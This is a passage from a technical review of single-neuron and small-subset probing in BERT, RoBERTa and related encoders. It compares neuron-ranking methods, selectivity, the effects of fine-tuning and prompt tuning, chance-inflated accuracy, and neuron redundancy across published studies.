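They also reversed each ranking to put the worst dimensions first, and added a random ranking. They then used all seven rankings with both the linear and the Gaussian classifier.

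In almost half of the 156 cases, every ranking did better than random and random did better than every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In the rest, the choice of classifier could matter more than the choice of neurons. In some, the Gaussian classifier did better with random or even reversed rankings than the linear classifier did with its own best neurons. In others, the Gaussian classifier failed because the activations did not fit its assumption, and the linear classifier beat it with random or reversed rankings.

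When both classifiers used the same ranking, the Gaussian one was significantly more accurate for six of the seven rankings with 10 neurons, and for five of the seven with 50 or 150. But it was less selective, so part of its advantage came from memorising words. It did surprisingly well in most of the part-of-speech cases, probably because pronouns, articles and similar words form small sets that are easy to memorise.

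For small sets of neurons, the linear classifier was more accurate using the Gaussian ranking than using its own. The Gaussian search tests each neuron alone before picking the first, whereas a linear probe sets all its weights together. Like Gurnee and colleagues' comparison, this result suggests that a regularised probe's weights are an unreliable guide to the best one or two neurons.

The objection applies mainly to claims about sets of dozens of neurons. It is weaker for single-neuron classifiers, because a threshold on one neuron can memorise very little, and two sensible ways of setting that threshold will usually give similar accuracy.

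### Information that the model may not use

Antverg and Belinkov also object that a probe finds information present in the activations, whether or not the model uses it. To test whether it does, they changed the top-ranked dimensions while the model was running and let the remaining layers predict the word.

In most cases, setting about 400 of the 768 dimensions to zero in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, did not change the predictions. The input contained no masked words, so the model only had to reproduce a word it had already been given, which may partly explain why it was so robust.

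They then shifted the selected dimensions from the average for one label towards the average for another, with larger steps for higher-ranked dimensions. A shift succeeded if the model predicted the same word with only the intended attribute changed, such as "made" for "makes". For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 Probeless dimensions succeeded for 37% of words, and the prediction was wrong in some way for 49%. Zeroing the same 50 dimensions succeeded for 0% of words and made the prediction wrong for 1%, so zeroing alone would have suggested that the model doesn't use these dimensions.

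The Gaussian ranking, which had done best with small sets in the probing tests, usually did worst here, and Probeless usually did best. In the last layer of an English-only BERT-base, the success rate for verb tense levelled off at 55% with 30 Probeless dimensions, 59% with 40 linear ones and 55% with 70 Gaussian ones. Even the smallest of these sets is far larger than a single neuron. For singular versus plural, the success rate in that layer never rose above 22% with any ranking.

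However, the comparison somewhat favours Probeless. Each shift is proportional to the gap between class means, and Probeless ranks dimensions by that same gap, so its top dimensions receive the largest shifts. The shifts were also large, up to eight times the gap, and may have pushed the activations outside their normal range. The results are good evidence that a ranking can do well with a probe but badly when used to change the model's activations, and weaker evidence that Probeless finds the dimensions BERT relies on most.

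### Do different methods find the same neurons?

Nobody knows the correct list of neurons for a concept, so Fan and colleagues measured how much six ranking methods agree, assuming that neurons that many methods select are more likely to be informative. The table gives each method's average Jaccard index with the others for parts of speech in BERT-base, using the top 10, 30 and 50 hidden-state dimensions of layers 1, 6 and 12.

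| Ranking method | Average overlap with the other methods |
|---|---|
| Probeless (gap between class means) | 0.269 |
| Elastic net | 0.258 |
| L1 | 0.240 |
| L2 | 0.177 |
| IoU (how often high activation coincides with the concept) | 0.156 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 |
| Random | 0.021 |

All the methods agree with one another more than they do with a random list, but the average overlap is modest. The paper's headline finding, that methods share over 60% of their top neurons, holds only for the closest pairs. Elastic net overlapped with L1 by up to 64%. In layer 1, elastic net overlapped with Probeless by 66%, and L1 overlapped with Probeless by 55%. L2 overlapped with the other regularised probes by at most 29%, which is expected if it spreads weight over groups of similar neurons.

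The zero rule makes the agreement between Probeless and L1 less surprising. Fan and colleagues find it notable because the methods are so different. But on balanced data, which they used, the first neuron to enter an L1 probe is always the one with the largest gap between class means, so both methods choose the same first neuron. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent methods would be. Fan and colleagues also warn that similar methods could act as a "lobby" and outvote a better one that disagrees.

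Agreement was also lower in BERT's last layer. On a second score, which gives more weight to the top of each list, L1's score fell from 0.545 in layer 6 to 0.395 in layer 12, and elastic net's fell by a similar amount. Probeless fell only from 0.550 to 0.515. The paper attributes this to high correlation among neurons in the last layer. If so, the two-neuron example applies on a larger scale, because an L1 probe has many near-copies to choose from and can return a short list that another reasonable method would not.

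A researcher looking for a single neuron can avoid most of these difficulties. A layer of BERT-base has only 768 hidden-state dimensions, so the researcher can fit a threshold to each one and pick the one that performs best on validation texts.

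## How accurate is the best single neuron in BERT and similar encoders?

Accuracy depends mainly on how far researchers adapted the model to the task before they looked for the neuron. On IMDB film reviews, the best hidden-state dimension found in a frozen BERT is 67% accurate, far below the sentiment neuron's 92.30%. After fine-tuning on the same reviews, the best dimension reaches 93.7%, but that figure reflects fine-tuning more than what BERT learned in pretraining.

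### Frozen BERT

Matton and de Oliveira (2019), in *Emergent Properties of Finetuned Language Representation Models*, repeated the sentiment-neuron test on BERT-base. They gave a linear classifier one dimension at a time from the CLS token's 768-dimensional last-layer vector. They picked the best dimension by cross-validation on the training texts and measured its accuracy on separate test texts. They also built sets of five by repeatedly adding whichever dimension helped most. Besides IMDB, they used AG News, which has four news topics, and DBpedia, which has 14 categories of encyclopedia article.

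| Dataset | Chance | Best neuron | Set of five | All 768 neurons | Above-chance share of the best neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 50% | 67.0% | 77.4% | 88.0% | 45% |
| AG News | 25% | 43.5% | 70.3% | 90.4% | 28% |
| DBpedia | 7.1% | 17.7% | 53.7% | 99.0% | 11% |

With 25,000 test reviews, the sampling error on IMDB is about 0.3 points, so the best neuron certainly carries some information about sentiment. But its above-chance share is 45%, compared with 98.6% for the sentiment neuron. If a neuron's values form two bell curves of equal width, one for each class, 67% accuracy means the class averages are about 0.9 standard deviations apart, compared with about 2.9 for the sentiment neuron.

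The topic results are even weaker. On AG News, which has four news topics, a classifier using the best neuron reached only 43.5% accuracy. A neuron that recognised one topic perfectly but could not distinguish the other three would let it reach 50%.

Matton and de Oliveira searched only one layer and one token, so a better neuron could exist elsewhere in BERT. More recent work on frozen BERT, such as Blicharz and Grunwald's, selects dozens of neurons instead of one, so the 2019 figures still seem closest to the original test.

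The two models' different training texts could explain part of the gap. In *Understanding Pre-trained BERT for Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis*, Xu, Shu and colleagues (2020) removed much of that difference by continuing BERT-base's pretraining on more than 20 gigabytes of Amazon and Yelp reviews, without sentiment labels. They then studied the hidden states of aspect words, which name the thing under review, such as "battery" or "screen".

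An L1-regularised probe on all 768 hidden-state dimensions reached an F1 score of 83% when predicting whether the reviewer liked the aspect. (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and 100% is perfect.) The probe gave some weight to many dimensions, and none stood out. The researchers didn't report the best single dimension's accuracy, and L1 weights are an unreliable guide to it, so this is weaker evidence than the IMDB result. But it suggests that training BERT on millions of reviews is not enough to give it a sentiment neuron.

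Xu and colleagues also looked for a neuron that separates aspect words from other words in both laptop and restaurant reviews. Dimension 180 had the largest weight, but on its own it reached an F1 of 31%, compared with 79% for all dimensions together.

Their better explanation seems to be that pretraining does little to make BERT keep the reviewer's opinion in a word's vector. BERT's last layer has to predict the hidden word, and "screen" is the right answer whether the reviewer loves the screen or hates it. They also suspect that 768 dimensions are too few for BERT to reserve one for sentiment. That seems less likely, because fine-tuned BERT can have a very accurate sentiment neuron with the same 768 dimensions.

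Single units do better on narrower concepts. *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2020) tested units in frozen models on 1,641 concepts, each defined by a word in one of its senses. For 1,344 concepts, the task was to separate sentences that contain the word in that sense from sentences without the word. For the other 297, it was to separate two senses of the same word, such as a written note and a musical note. The paper scored each unit's highest value in each sentence by average precision, which is 1 when every sentence with the concept ranks above every sentence without it.

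BERT-base had a unit scoring at least 0.997 for only 14 of the 1,344 easier concepts, and one scoring at least 0.985 for 17 of the 297 harder ones. These thresholds are very strict, and a unit can miss them and still be a good classifier. The researchers chose them because the resulting counts best tracked the models' scores on standard benchmarks. In RoBERTa-large, which has BERT's architecture but was trained differently and on more data, almost all the easier concepts had a unit scoring above 0.90. However, a unit can pass the easier test by detecting a single word, which is much simpler than tracking sentiment.

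### Prompt-tuned RoBERTa

Wang and colleagues' "skill neurons", which are feed-forward units in RoBERTa-base, are far more accurate. The researchers used prompt tuning, training 127 vectors until the model filled a masked position with the right label word, such as "Positive". They read the units' activations at those vectors' positions.

Let a(N, p, x) be the activation of unit N at prompt position p when the model reads text x, and let m(N, p) be its average over the training texts. The predictivity of a unit is

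Acc(N, p) = share of validation texts where "a(N, p, x) > m(N, p)" matches "x is positive"

Pred(N, p) = max(Acc(N, p), 1 − Acc(N, p))

Pred(N) = average, over five separately trained prompts, of the highest Pred(N, p) in each prompt

Wang and colleagues compared the accuracy of the best units with that of the prompt-tuned model. As controls, they repeated the search with random prompts, with handwritten prompts, and in a RoBERTa with random weights.

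| Task | Prompt-tuned model | Best unit, tuned prompt | Best unit, random prompt | Best unit, hand-written prompt | Best unit, random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (Stanford film-review sentences) | 91.8% | 91.6% | 78.1% | 83.3% | 52.8% |
| IMDB | 91.6% | 92.0% | 76.7% | 75.1% | 58.0% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 85.7% | 86.0% | 69.5% | 65.2% | 54.3% |
| MNLI (does one sentence imply, contradict or leave open another?) | 76.8% | 74.7% | 39.8% | 40.5% | 32.2% |
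| Tweets (positive, negative or neutral) | 70.0% | 56.0% | 48.2% | 48.6% | 48.3% |
| AG News, two topics | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.0% | 95.9% | 62.7% |
| DBpedia, two topics | 99.7% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 60.9% |

The figures for MNLI and the tweets, which have three classes each, are for a logistic regression on two units. The topic tasks are easy because the researchers kept only business and sports from AG News, and companies and athletes from DBpedia.

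The two skill neurons clearly fail only on the tweets. The random model scored 48.3% in every trial, which suggests that its classifier always gave the most common answer. If so, 48.3% is the fair chance level, and the skill neurons' above-chance share is only 35%. They may do poorly because a neutral class requires more than one cut-off between good and bad, or because tweets are harder to read than reviews.

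Wang and colleagues conclude that pretraining most likely creates the skill neurons and that prompt tuning only reveals them. The controls partly support this. With a hand-written prompt, the best unit already reaches about 80% of the tuned model's above-chance accuracy on SST-2. But untrained prompts give only 60–64% on IMDB, and on the tweets they do no better than the random model.

These untrained-prompt results are also the closest thing to a test of feed-forward units in a frozen model. On IMDB, their accuracy is up to ten points higher than the 67.0% of BERT's best hidden-state dimension, but they come from a different model and a much larger search. RoBERTa-base has 36,864 feed-forward units, each with a separate activation at each of 127 positions, for a total of about 4.7 million candidates.

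Accuracy depends heavily on where the researchers read the activations. They found hardly any highly predictive units when they used a unit's average or maximum activation over the text's ordinary words. Someone who simply passes reviews through a pretrained encoder and thresholds one unit should therefore not expect 92% accuracy.

When Wang and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the skill neurons, the model's accuracy fell much further than when they disturbed neurons in random order. The same neurons mattered in models adapted by two other methods that leave the neurons' weights unchanged. This is good evidence that the top-ranked neurons matter as a group, but it doesn't isolate the single best one, because disturbing each neuron separately would have taken too much computation.

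The noise test also helps explain a disagreement over whether selective units matter, because the answer depends on how one defines selectivity. Adding noise to the top units did clearly more damage than adding it to random ones when Wang and colleagues ranked units by predictivity, but not when they used the selectivity index from *On the importance of single directions for generalization*.

It is less clear what the best sentiment unit responds to. Wang and colleagues list the words most and least associated with it and say that these do not convey sentiment. That is true of the top of the list, which contains fragments such as "AGES" and "TING". But the bottom includes "sham", "bogus", "uneven" and "unnatural", which could plausibly appear in an unfavourable film review, so the unit may be less abstract than they suggest.

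*On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning* (Ackermann and Ohmer, 2023) replicated the main finding in RoBERTa-base and extended it to T5's encoder. In RoBERTa, the best units were again about as accurate as the prompt-tuned model. Zeroing the top 1–15% of units reduced accuracy much more than zeroing random units.

Ackermann and Ohmer then used adversarial texts, which are altered slightly to mislead a model without changing the meaning. In RoBERTa, a unit's rank on the original texts had almost no correlation with its rank on the altered ones (between −0.01 and 0.07). In T5, the correlation was 0.57 to 0.84. They also found that the best units beat the model itself on the altered texts, but that was easy because RoBERTa scored only 45.3% on the sentiment task, where guessing would give about 50%.

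### Fine-tuned BERT

Matton and de Oliveira repeated their search after fine-tuning BERT on each dataset. On IMDB, the best hidden-state dimension scored 93.7%, the same as all 768 together, and about 7% of the dimensions (about 54) scored above 93%. On AG News, which has four topics, the best dimension scored 83.6%, compared with 94.7% for all dimensions. On DBpedia, which has 14 categories, the best dimension scored 60.9%, compared with 99.3% for all dimensions. With as many dimensions as there were classes, accuracy was within half a point of the full vector on all three datasets.

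Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, asked whether the accurate dimensions are also the ones with unusually large variance. They define an outlier dimension as one whose variance is at least five times the average. They fine-tuned eight models on five tasks, four times each, and tested single dimensions of the last layer's sentence vector with a simple rule:

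predict label 1 if x > μ + ε, otherwise label 0

Here x is the dimension's value for the text and μ is its average over 500 training texts. They tried every ε from −50 to 50 in steps of 0.5, in both directions, and kept the version with the highest training accuracy. The table gives their results for BERT. The task in QQP and MRPC is to decide whether two questions or sentences mean the same thing, and in RTE it is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

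| Task | Fine-tuned BERT | Dimension with the largest variance | Best dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.9% | 77.6% | 91.4% |
| QNLI | 90.1% | 69.7% | 89.7% |
| QQP | 90.1% | 68.3% | 87.6% |
| MRPC | 84.8% | 76.0% | 80.7% |
| RTE | 61.0% | 55.6% | 61.7% |

On QNLI, a classifier that uses only the dimension with the largest variance loses 22.7% of the full model's accuracy, while one that uses only the dimension with the fifth-largest variance loses 0.56%. A researcher who tested only the largest-variance dimension would have wrongly concluded that no single dimension of fine-tuned BERT could do the task.

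Across all 768 dimensions, Rudman and colleagues found that accuracy rises strongly with variance on most tasks, though only mildly for BERT on RTE. Some of this link is arithmetic. If two equally common classes have averages d apart, and the variance within each class is s², the total variance is

s² + d² / 4

Moving the classes apart increases both the accuracy of a threshold and the variance. With s² = 0.1, increasing d from 0.2 to 4 raises the variance from 0.11 to 4.1. The change in BERT was similar. The average variance of its most extreme dimension rose from 0.10 before fine-tuning to 4.87 after it, and the number of different outlier dimensions, counted over all tasks and runs, rose from 2 to 62. So a large variance often results from fine-tuning on the label, and doesn't necessarily mean that the dimension was important for the task beforehand.

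Fukuhata and Kano (2025), in *Few Dimensions are Enough*, fine-tuned BERT-base in the normal way and then let the final classifier use only two or three randomly chosen dimensions of the CLS vector. They picked the best combinations on validation texts and scored them on test texts. The best pairs did almost as well as the full vector on most tasks:

| Task | All 768 dimensions | Best pair |
|---|---|---|
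| SST-2 | 94.8% | 94.2% |
| QQP | 90.1% | 89.0% |
| QNLI | 88.7% | 87.9% |
| MRPC | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| RTE | 67.5% | 65.3% |
| MNLI | 83.2% | 75.1% |

A pair also came close on two tasks that use other measures. Its correlation on sentence similarity was 0.86 instead of 0.89, and its score on grammatical acceptability was 54.3 instead of 53.1. The exception was MNLI, the only task here with three classes, where using three dimensions raised accuracy only to 78.8%.

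Good combinations were easy to find. Fukuhata and Kano reached 94.3% on SST-2 after trying only 75 of the roughly 75 million ways to choose three of 768 dimensions. Any given dimension had only about a one-in-four chance of appearing in those 75 sets, so the result cannot depend on one special neuron.

When they froze BERT instead and trained two new layers on top, accuracy on SST-2 fell to 78.4%, so two dimensions of the fine-tuned model did much better than all 768 dimensions of the frozen one. The 78.4% is probably too low, since Reimers and Gurevych got 84.1% from a logistic regression on frozen CLS vectors, but the two fine-tuned dimensions beat that figure too.

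### How fine-tuning spreads a label across neurons

A typical fine-tuning setup computes a score w · h + b from the CLS vector h and turns it into a probability p of the positive label. If t is 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one, the gradient of the loss for dimension j is

∂loss / ∂h_j = (p − t) × w_j

Training changes BERT's weights to move h_j against this gradient. For a positive text, p − t is negative, so h_j rises if w_j is positive and falls if w_j is negative. For a negative text, h_j moves the opposite way. The classifier usually starts with small random weights, almost none of them exactly zero, so training pushes the two classes apart in nearly every dimension at once, including dimensions that were unrelated to the label before training.

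*Linguistic Collapse* (2024), a study of this kind of geometry in language models, describes "neural collapse", which can emerge late in training. The last-layer vectors of each class shrink towards the class average, and the classifier's weights line up with those averages. If this happened with two classes, every text would land near one of two points. Any dimension in which the points differ would then give the same answer as the whole vector, including the same mistakes. That would explain why one dimension and all 768 both score 93.7% on IMDB.

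Accuracy is much lower on DBpedia, at 60.9%. This may be because a single dimension has to place all 14 classes along one line, where they easily overlap.

Full collapse is an idealisation. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) notes that standard training does not enforce it, and BERT is fine-tuned for only a few passes through the data. But partial collapse is enough to produce many accurate neurons. In a part-of-speech task, *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) observed that the centres of three label groups started close together in BERT's last layer and moved apart during fine-tuning.

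Prompt tuning does not change the weights, but it puts similar pressure on the activations at the prompt positions, so results from frozen BERT and from untrained prompts are better evidence of what pretraining provides.

### How good can a useless neuron look?

Choosing the best of many neurons also inflates its measured accuracy. If a neuron is unrelated to the label, its measured accuracy on n balanced texts varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 50/√n percentage points, or 5 points for 100 texts. The best of many such neurons will be several standard deviations above 50%.

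Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for how many. For the largest of k independent draws from a normal distribution, the expected value is about

(0.2069 × ln(ln k) + 0.942)⁴

standard deviations above the mean. For the 9,216 hidden-state dimensions in BERT-base's 12 layers, this is 3.84. With 100 texts, the best useless neuron is therefore expected to score 50 + 3.84 × 5 ≈ 69%. With 10,000 texts, the standard deviation is only 0.5 points and the best score is about 52%.

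| Candidates searched | 100 texts | 1,000 texts | 10,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (one layer's hidden state) | 66% | 55% | 52% |
| 9,216 (hidden states of 12 layers) | 69% | 56% | 52% |
| 36,864 (all feed-forward units) | 71% | 57% | 52% |
| 4.7 million (feed-forward units at 127 positions) | 76% | 58% | 53% |

The number of texts affects the best neuron's chance accuracy much more than the number of candidate neurons does. On 100 texts, a search through useless neurons can match by chance the 67% accuracy that frozen BERT's best dimension really achieved on IMDB.

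Real neurons are correlated, which usually makes the effect smaller, because a near-copy of a neuron adds little chance of a higher score by luck. *Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) shows that the expected maximum of k normal variables with mean zero is at most √(2 ln k) standard deviations, even if the variables are not independent. For 9,216 neurons, this limit is 4.27 standard deviations, or about 71% accuracy on 100 texts. Neither figure accounts for choosing each neuron's threshold on the same texts, which would further raise the accuracy reached by chance.

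Matton and de Oliveira avoided this problem by scoring the chosen neuron on separate texts, but Wang and colleagues report the top unit's predictivity on the same validation texts they used to rank the units. This has little effect on their main results because the validation sets are large. If the leading candidates are all about 92% accurate, then by Nobel's limit, luck could add at most about two points on IMDB's 5,000 validation reviews. However, the best unit beat the prompt-tuned model by only 0.4 points, so there is no good reason to think that one unit really outperforms the model.

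Fukuhata and Kano's results on RTE, a small dataset, show how much difference a separate test set can make. The best pair of dimensions scored 70.4% on the validation texts, 4.7 points above the full vector. On the test texts, the same pair scored 65.3%, 2.2 points below the full vector.

Held-out texts from the same source correct for luck, but they don't test transfer. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information* (2026), a study of newer generative models, one neuron inside an attention head of Qwen3.5-4B separated the classes perfectly on held-out data, as did a detector that used nine whole heads. In the transfer test, the whole-head detector still ranked the cases well, but the single-neuron detector did not.

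## How widely does BERT spread linguistic information across its neurons?

A single hidden-state dimension of frozen BERT classifies sentiment and topic poorly, so a usable classifier has to combine several. The number required is easiest to measure for grammar, because linguists have labelled large collections of text word by word. For one grammatical attribute, such as tense, about 35 of 768 dimensions hold most of the information a probe can extract. On tasks with dozens of labels, a probe using a few hundred selected dimensions matches one using all neurons, but a probe using the same number of random dimensions also scores within three points of the all-neuron probe.

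### Focal, compact and redundant properties

Researchers usually look for the best set of neurons at each size k, train a probe on it and plot accuracy against k. A property is focal if a probe on one neuron is nearly as accurate as a probe on all of them, and compact if this takes a few dozen neurons. It is redundant if many different sets of neurons suffice. The curve includes only one set of each size, so testing for redundancy requires a second curve for random sets, preferably drawn from the neurons that the first selection left out.

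The accuracies in this table are invented. They describe a layer of 768 neurons in which the all-neuron probe reaches 90%.

| Pattern | Best neuron | Best 30 neurons | Random 300 of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal, not redundant | 89% | 90% | 53% |
| Focal and redundant | 89% | 90% | 88% |
| Compact, not redundant | 67% | 88% | 55% |
| Compact and redundant | 67% | 88% | 87% |
| Neither compact nor redundant | 55% | 62% | 72% |

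The sentiment neuron of 2017 belongs in the second row, since it nearly matched the all-neuron probe and deleting it did almost no harm.

### A probe that works on any subset

Finding the best set of dimensions by trial and error is slow. Even a greedy search, which adds one dimension at a time, takes more than 37,000 probes to choose 50 of 768 dimensions, and most kinds of probe must be trained again for each set tested.

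Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, avoided the retraining with a Gaussian probe. For each value v of an attribute, such as "past" or "present", the probe stores how common the value is, p(v), the average vector μ_v of words with that value, and a covariance matrix Σ_v, which records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. It then applies Bayes' rule to a word's vector h:

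p(v | h) = p(v) N(h; μ_v, Σ_v) / Σ_u p(u) N(h; μ_u, Σ_u)

N is the density of a multivariate normal distribution, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the attribute's values u. To test dimensions 12 and 400 by themselves, the researcher deletes every other entry from the averages and every other row and column from the covariance matrices. This leaves the correct normal distribution for those two dimensions, so one round of training is enough for every subset of dimensions.

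Suppose singular words average 0 on a single dimension and plural words average 2, both with a variance of 1, and the two are equally common. For a word with a value of 1.5, the plural density is e^(−0.125) / e^(−1.125) = 2.7 times the singular one. The probe therefore gives "plural" a probability of 2.7/3.7, or 73%.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues ran the search on the last layer of multilingual BERT and on fastText, an older system that gives each word the same 300-number vector in every context. They covered attributes such as tense, number, gender and case across 36 languages. Besides accuracy, they measured the share of the uncertainty about the attribute that the probe removes, from 0 for a useless probe to 1 for a perfect one. Accuracy alone would have been misleading for Latin. The probe averaged slightly over 65%, but always giving the most common answer would also have scored 65%,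 and the probe removed roughly none of the uncertainty.

With two dimensions, fastText removed 0.306 of the uncertainty on average, about twice as much as BERT. With 50 dimensions, the gap narrowed to 0.053. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues conclude that an attribute takes roughly 10 dimensions in fastText and 35 in BERT, and that accuracy hardly improves beyond 50. (The survey by Sajjad and colleagues mistakenly gives the fastText figure as two.) Torroba Hennigen's team calls fastText's coding "focal", but by the definitions above both it and BERT's are compact. The difference is also smaller as a share of each vector, at 3.3% for fastText (10 of 300 dimensions) and 4.6% for BERT (35 of 768).

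BERT generally spread the information across more dimensions than fastText did, plausibly because a BERT vector represents the sentence around a word as well as the word itself, while a fastText vector represents only the word. In the Indic languages, however, BERT had more of the information in its first two dimensions than fastText did, and with 50 dimensions it represented animacy, gender and number better.

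The figure of 35 depends on the probe, which assumes that activations are normally distributed. Real activations often aren't, and the probe's estimate sometimes fell as dimensions were added. The researchers therefore reported, for each set, the best score of any smaller set within it. A curve can flatten because the remaining dimensions add nothing or because the probe fits badly, and the two cases look the same. Still, *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) compared this Gaussian probe with several others on BERT and found it the most accurate except with large numbers of dimensions, so the probe's results for small sets are probably fair.

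### Tasks with many labels

*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) studied larger tasks. Part-of-speech tagging assigns each word one of 44 labels, such as plural noun. Semantic tagging has 73 labels, such as location. Chunking marks where phrases begin and continue, with 22 labels. CCG supertagging, the hardest, has 1,272 labels that describe how a word combines grammatically with its neighbours.

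The four models were BERT-base, XLNet, ELMo and T-ELMo. XLNet is a transformer of BERT's size that learned to predict words in varying orders. ELMo is a recurrent network, and T-ELMo is its transformer counterpart. The researchers joined the outputs of all the layers, including the input embeddings, which gave BERT 13 × 768 = 9,984 hidden-state dimensions. They trained an elastic-net probe, ranked the dimensions by weight, and retrained the probe on more and more of the top-ranked dimensions until its accuracy was within about half a point of that of the probe trained on all of them.

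| Task | BERT | XLNet | T-ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons available | 9,984 | 9,984 | 7,168 | 3,072 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 400 | 400 | 430 | 368 |
| Semantic tagging | 400 | 400 | 716 | 307 |
| Chunking | 1,000 | 1,000 | 860 | 983 |
| CCG supertagging | 1,500 | 1,500 | 2,365 | 1,014 |

These sets are at least ten times larger than the 35 dimensions that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found, but the results hardly conflict. A part-of-speech tagger has to distinguish 44 classes, while an attribute such as tense often has only two or three values. The search that produced these sets also added about 1% of the network at a time, or 100 neurons in BERT, so it could not have found a set of a few dozen.

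The small sets had one clear advantage, which was higher selectivity (a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on random ones). For part-of-speech tagging in BERT, selectivity was 14 points with all neurons and 32 with the selected 400, so the probe that used all neurons relied more on memorising words.

Durrani and colleagues conclude that syntax needs more neurons than properties of single words. The number of labels cannot explain this, since chunking has half as many labels as part-of-speech tagging but needed more than twice as many neurons. However, a second paper from the same group, *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020), weakens the conclusion. When a set of neurons had to keep at least 97% of the all-neuron accuracy, CCG supertagging in BERT needed 330 neurons, the same as semantic tagging, and chunking needed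 750. The size of the smallest set depends heavily on how much accuracy one is willing to lose, and the order of the tasks evidently does too.

The finding that some kinds of word need fewer neurons than others seems more secure. In the 2020 experiments, interjections and the word "to" needed fewer neurons than plural proper nouns in all four models. Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2022) extended the work in *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models* and found that determiners and numbers needed as few as 10 neurons, while nouns and verbs needed many more. They suggest this is because nouns and verbs occur in more varied contexts. A simpler explanation for determiners is that there are so few of them that a probe can succeed by recognising "the", "a" and some others, without relying on a general representation of determiners.

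### Was BERT the most distributed model?

The 2020 paper describes BERT as the most distributed of the four models, based on two observations. The selected neurons came from every layer of BERT but mostly from a few layers of the other models. Different labels also shared many of the same neurons in BERT and the two ELMo models, whereas each label in XLNet had a short list of neurons that it mostly did not share. The sizes of the sets of selected neurons do not support the description, because XLNet needed exactly as many neurons as BERT on every task, and ELMo needed a larger share of its network than BERT did.

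The first observation is open to doubt because neuron variance differs greatly between layers, as Sajjad and colleagues warn in their survey. Without standardisation, a layer's scale can affect how many of the top neurons come from it.

Better evidence comes from the 2022 paper, in which Durrani and colleagues trained new probes on the bottom 5% of neurons in the part-of-speech ranking, before and after fine-tuning each model on other tasks. After fine-tuning on QNLI, the task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, probe accuracy fell from 91.2% to 10.4% in XLNet but went from 93.2% to 93.5% in BERT. BERT therefore kept grammatical information even in its lowest-ranked neurons, at least after fine-tuning on QNLI.

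### Random neurons do nearly as well

That paper also compared the selected sets with random sets of the same size. The table gives the results for frozen BERT after retraining a probe on each set.

| Task and share of neurons kept | All neurons | Top-ranked | Random | Bottom-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging, 5% | 96.2% | 95.9% | 94.1% | 93.2% |
| Semantic tagging, 5% | 92.1% | 92.2% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
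| Chunking, 10% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 92.6% | 91.6% |

A random set of 499 of BERT's 9,984 neurons is enough for 94.1% accuracy on part-of-speech tagging. The ranking still matters, since the random set makes about 44% more errors than the top-ranked one.

Part of this success doesn't depend on context, because many words have the same part of speech almost everywhere. Dalvi and colleagues trained a probe on BERT's input embeddings alone, before any layer had combined information from different words, and it reached 89.6%. The random neurons achieve roughly 70% of the gain that the rest of BERT adds to that baseline. In chunking, where the embeddings reach only 77.5%, the random neurons achieve about 86% of the gain. These shares are approximate because the two papers used different amounts of training text, but the random sets clearly contain information about context as well as word identity.

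An earlier test in the same paper found lower accuracy with more neurons because it did not retrain the probe. The researchers kept a random 20% of the neurons, four times as many, and set the others to zero. Part-of-speech accuracy fell to 28.5%. Suppose ten identical neurons are 1 for nouns and 0 for other words, and a probe gives each a weight of 0.4 and subtracts 2. Its score is +2 for nouns and −2 for other words. If eight neurons are set to zero, the score for nouns becomes 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so the probe no longer labels any word a noun. A new probe can restore the original scores by giving the two remaining neurons weights of 2. Zeroing without retraining measures how much the old probe relied on the missing neurons, so it cannot show whether the remaining ones contain the information.

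### How many neurons can one drop?

Dalvi and colleagues also measured redundancy without using any labels. They recorded the activations of all 9,984 neurons in BERT over a set of texts and defined the distance between two neurons as

distance = 1 − |correlation|

Researchers grouped neurons that were close together, kept one at random from each group and trained probes on the remaining neurons. With a distance limit of 0.7, this left an average of 1,488 BERT neurons across 11 tasks, and average accuracy fell from 88.3% to 88.2%. Their paper's headline claim that 85% of BERT's neurons are redundant comes from this result.

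The headline result needs some qualification, because a distance of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.3, and two neurons with that correlation share 9% of their variance. Most of the discarded neurons were therefore unnecessary for these tasks but were not copies of the ones that were kept. With a distance limit of 0.3, which requires correlations of about 0.7, the method removed 51% of the neurons on average.

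The average also mixes two kinds of model. The researchers used frozen BERT for the four word-level tasks but fine-tuned it first for the seven sentence-level tasks. In frozen BERT, a limit of 0.7 left about 790 neurons and a limit of 0.8 left about 760. Both are close to 768, the width of one layer, probably because each block adds its output to the hidden state. Dimension 5 after layer 6 is therefore largely the same as dimension 5 after layer 7, and the clustering would merge them. Consistent with this, the researchers found that about 95% of groups contained neurons only from the same layer or adjacent ones. If this explanation is right, much of the redundancy comes from counting the same 768 dimensions 13 times, and a single layer should have less of it.

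Whole layers are redundant in the same sense. For part-of-speech tagging, a probe on any single layer from the second to the twelfth performed within 1% of a probe on all layers together.

For each task, the researchers then used labels to find the smallest set of neurons that kept at least 97% of the performance achieved with all neurons. The table gives the ten classification tasks.

| Task | BERT | Neurons kept | Accuracy with all neurons | Accuracy with kept neurons |
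|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | frozen | 290 | 95.7% | 94.3% |
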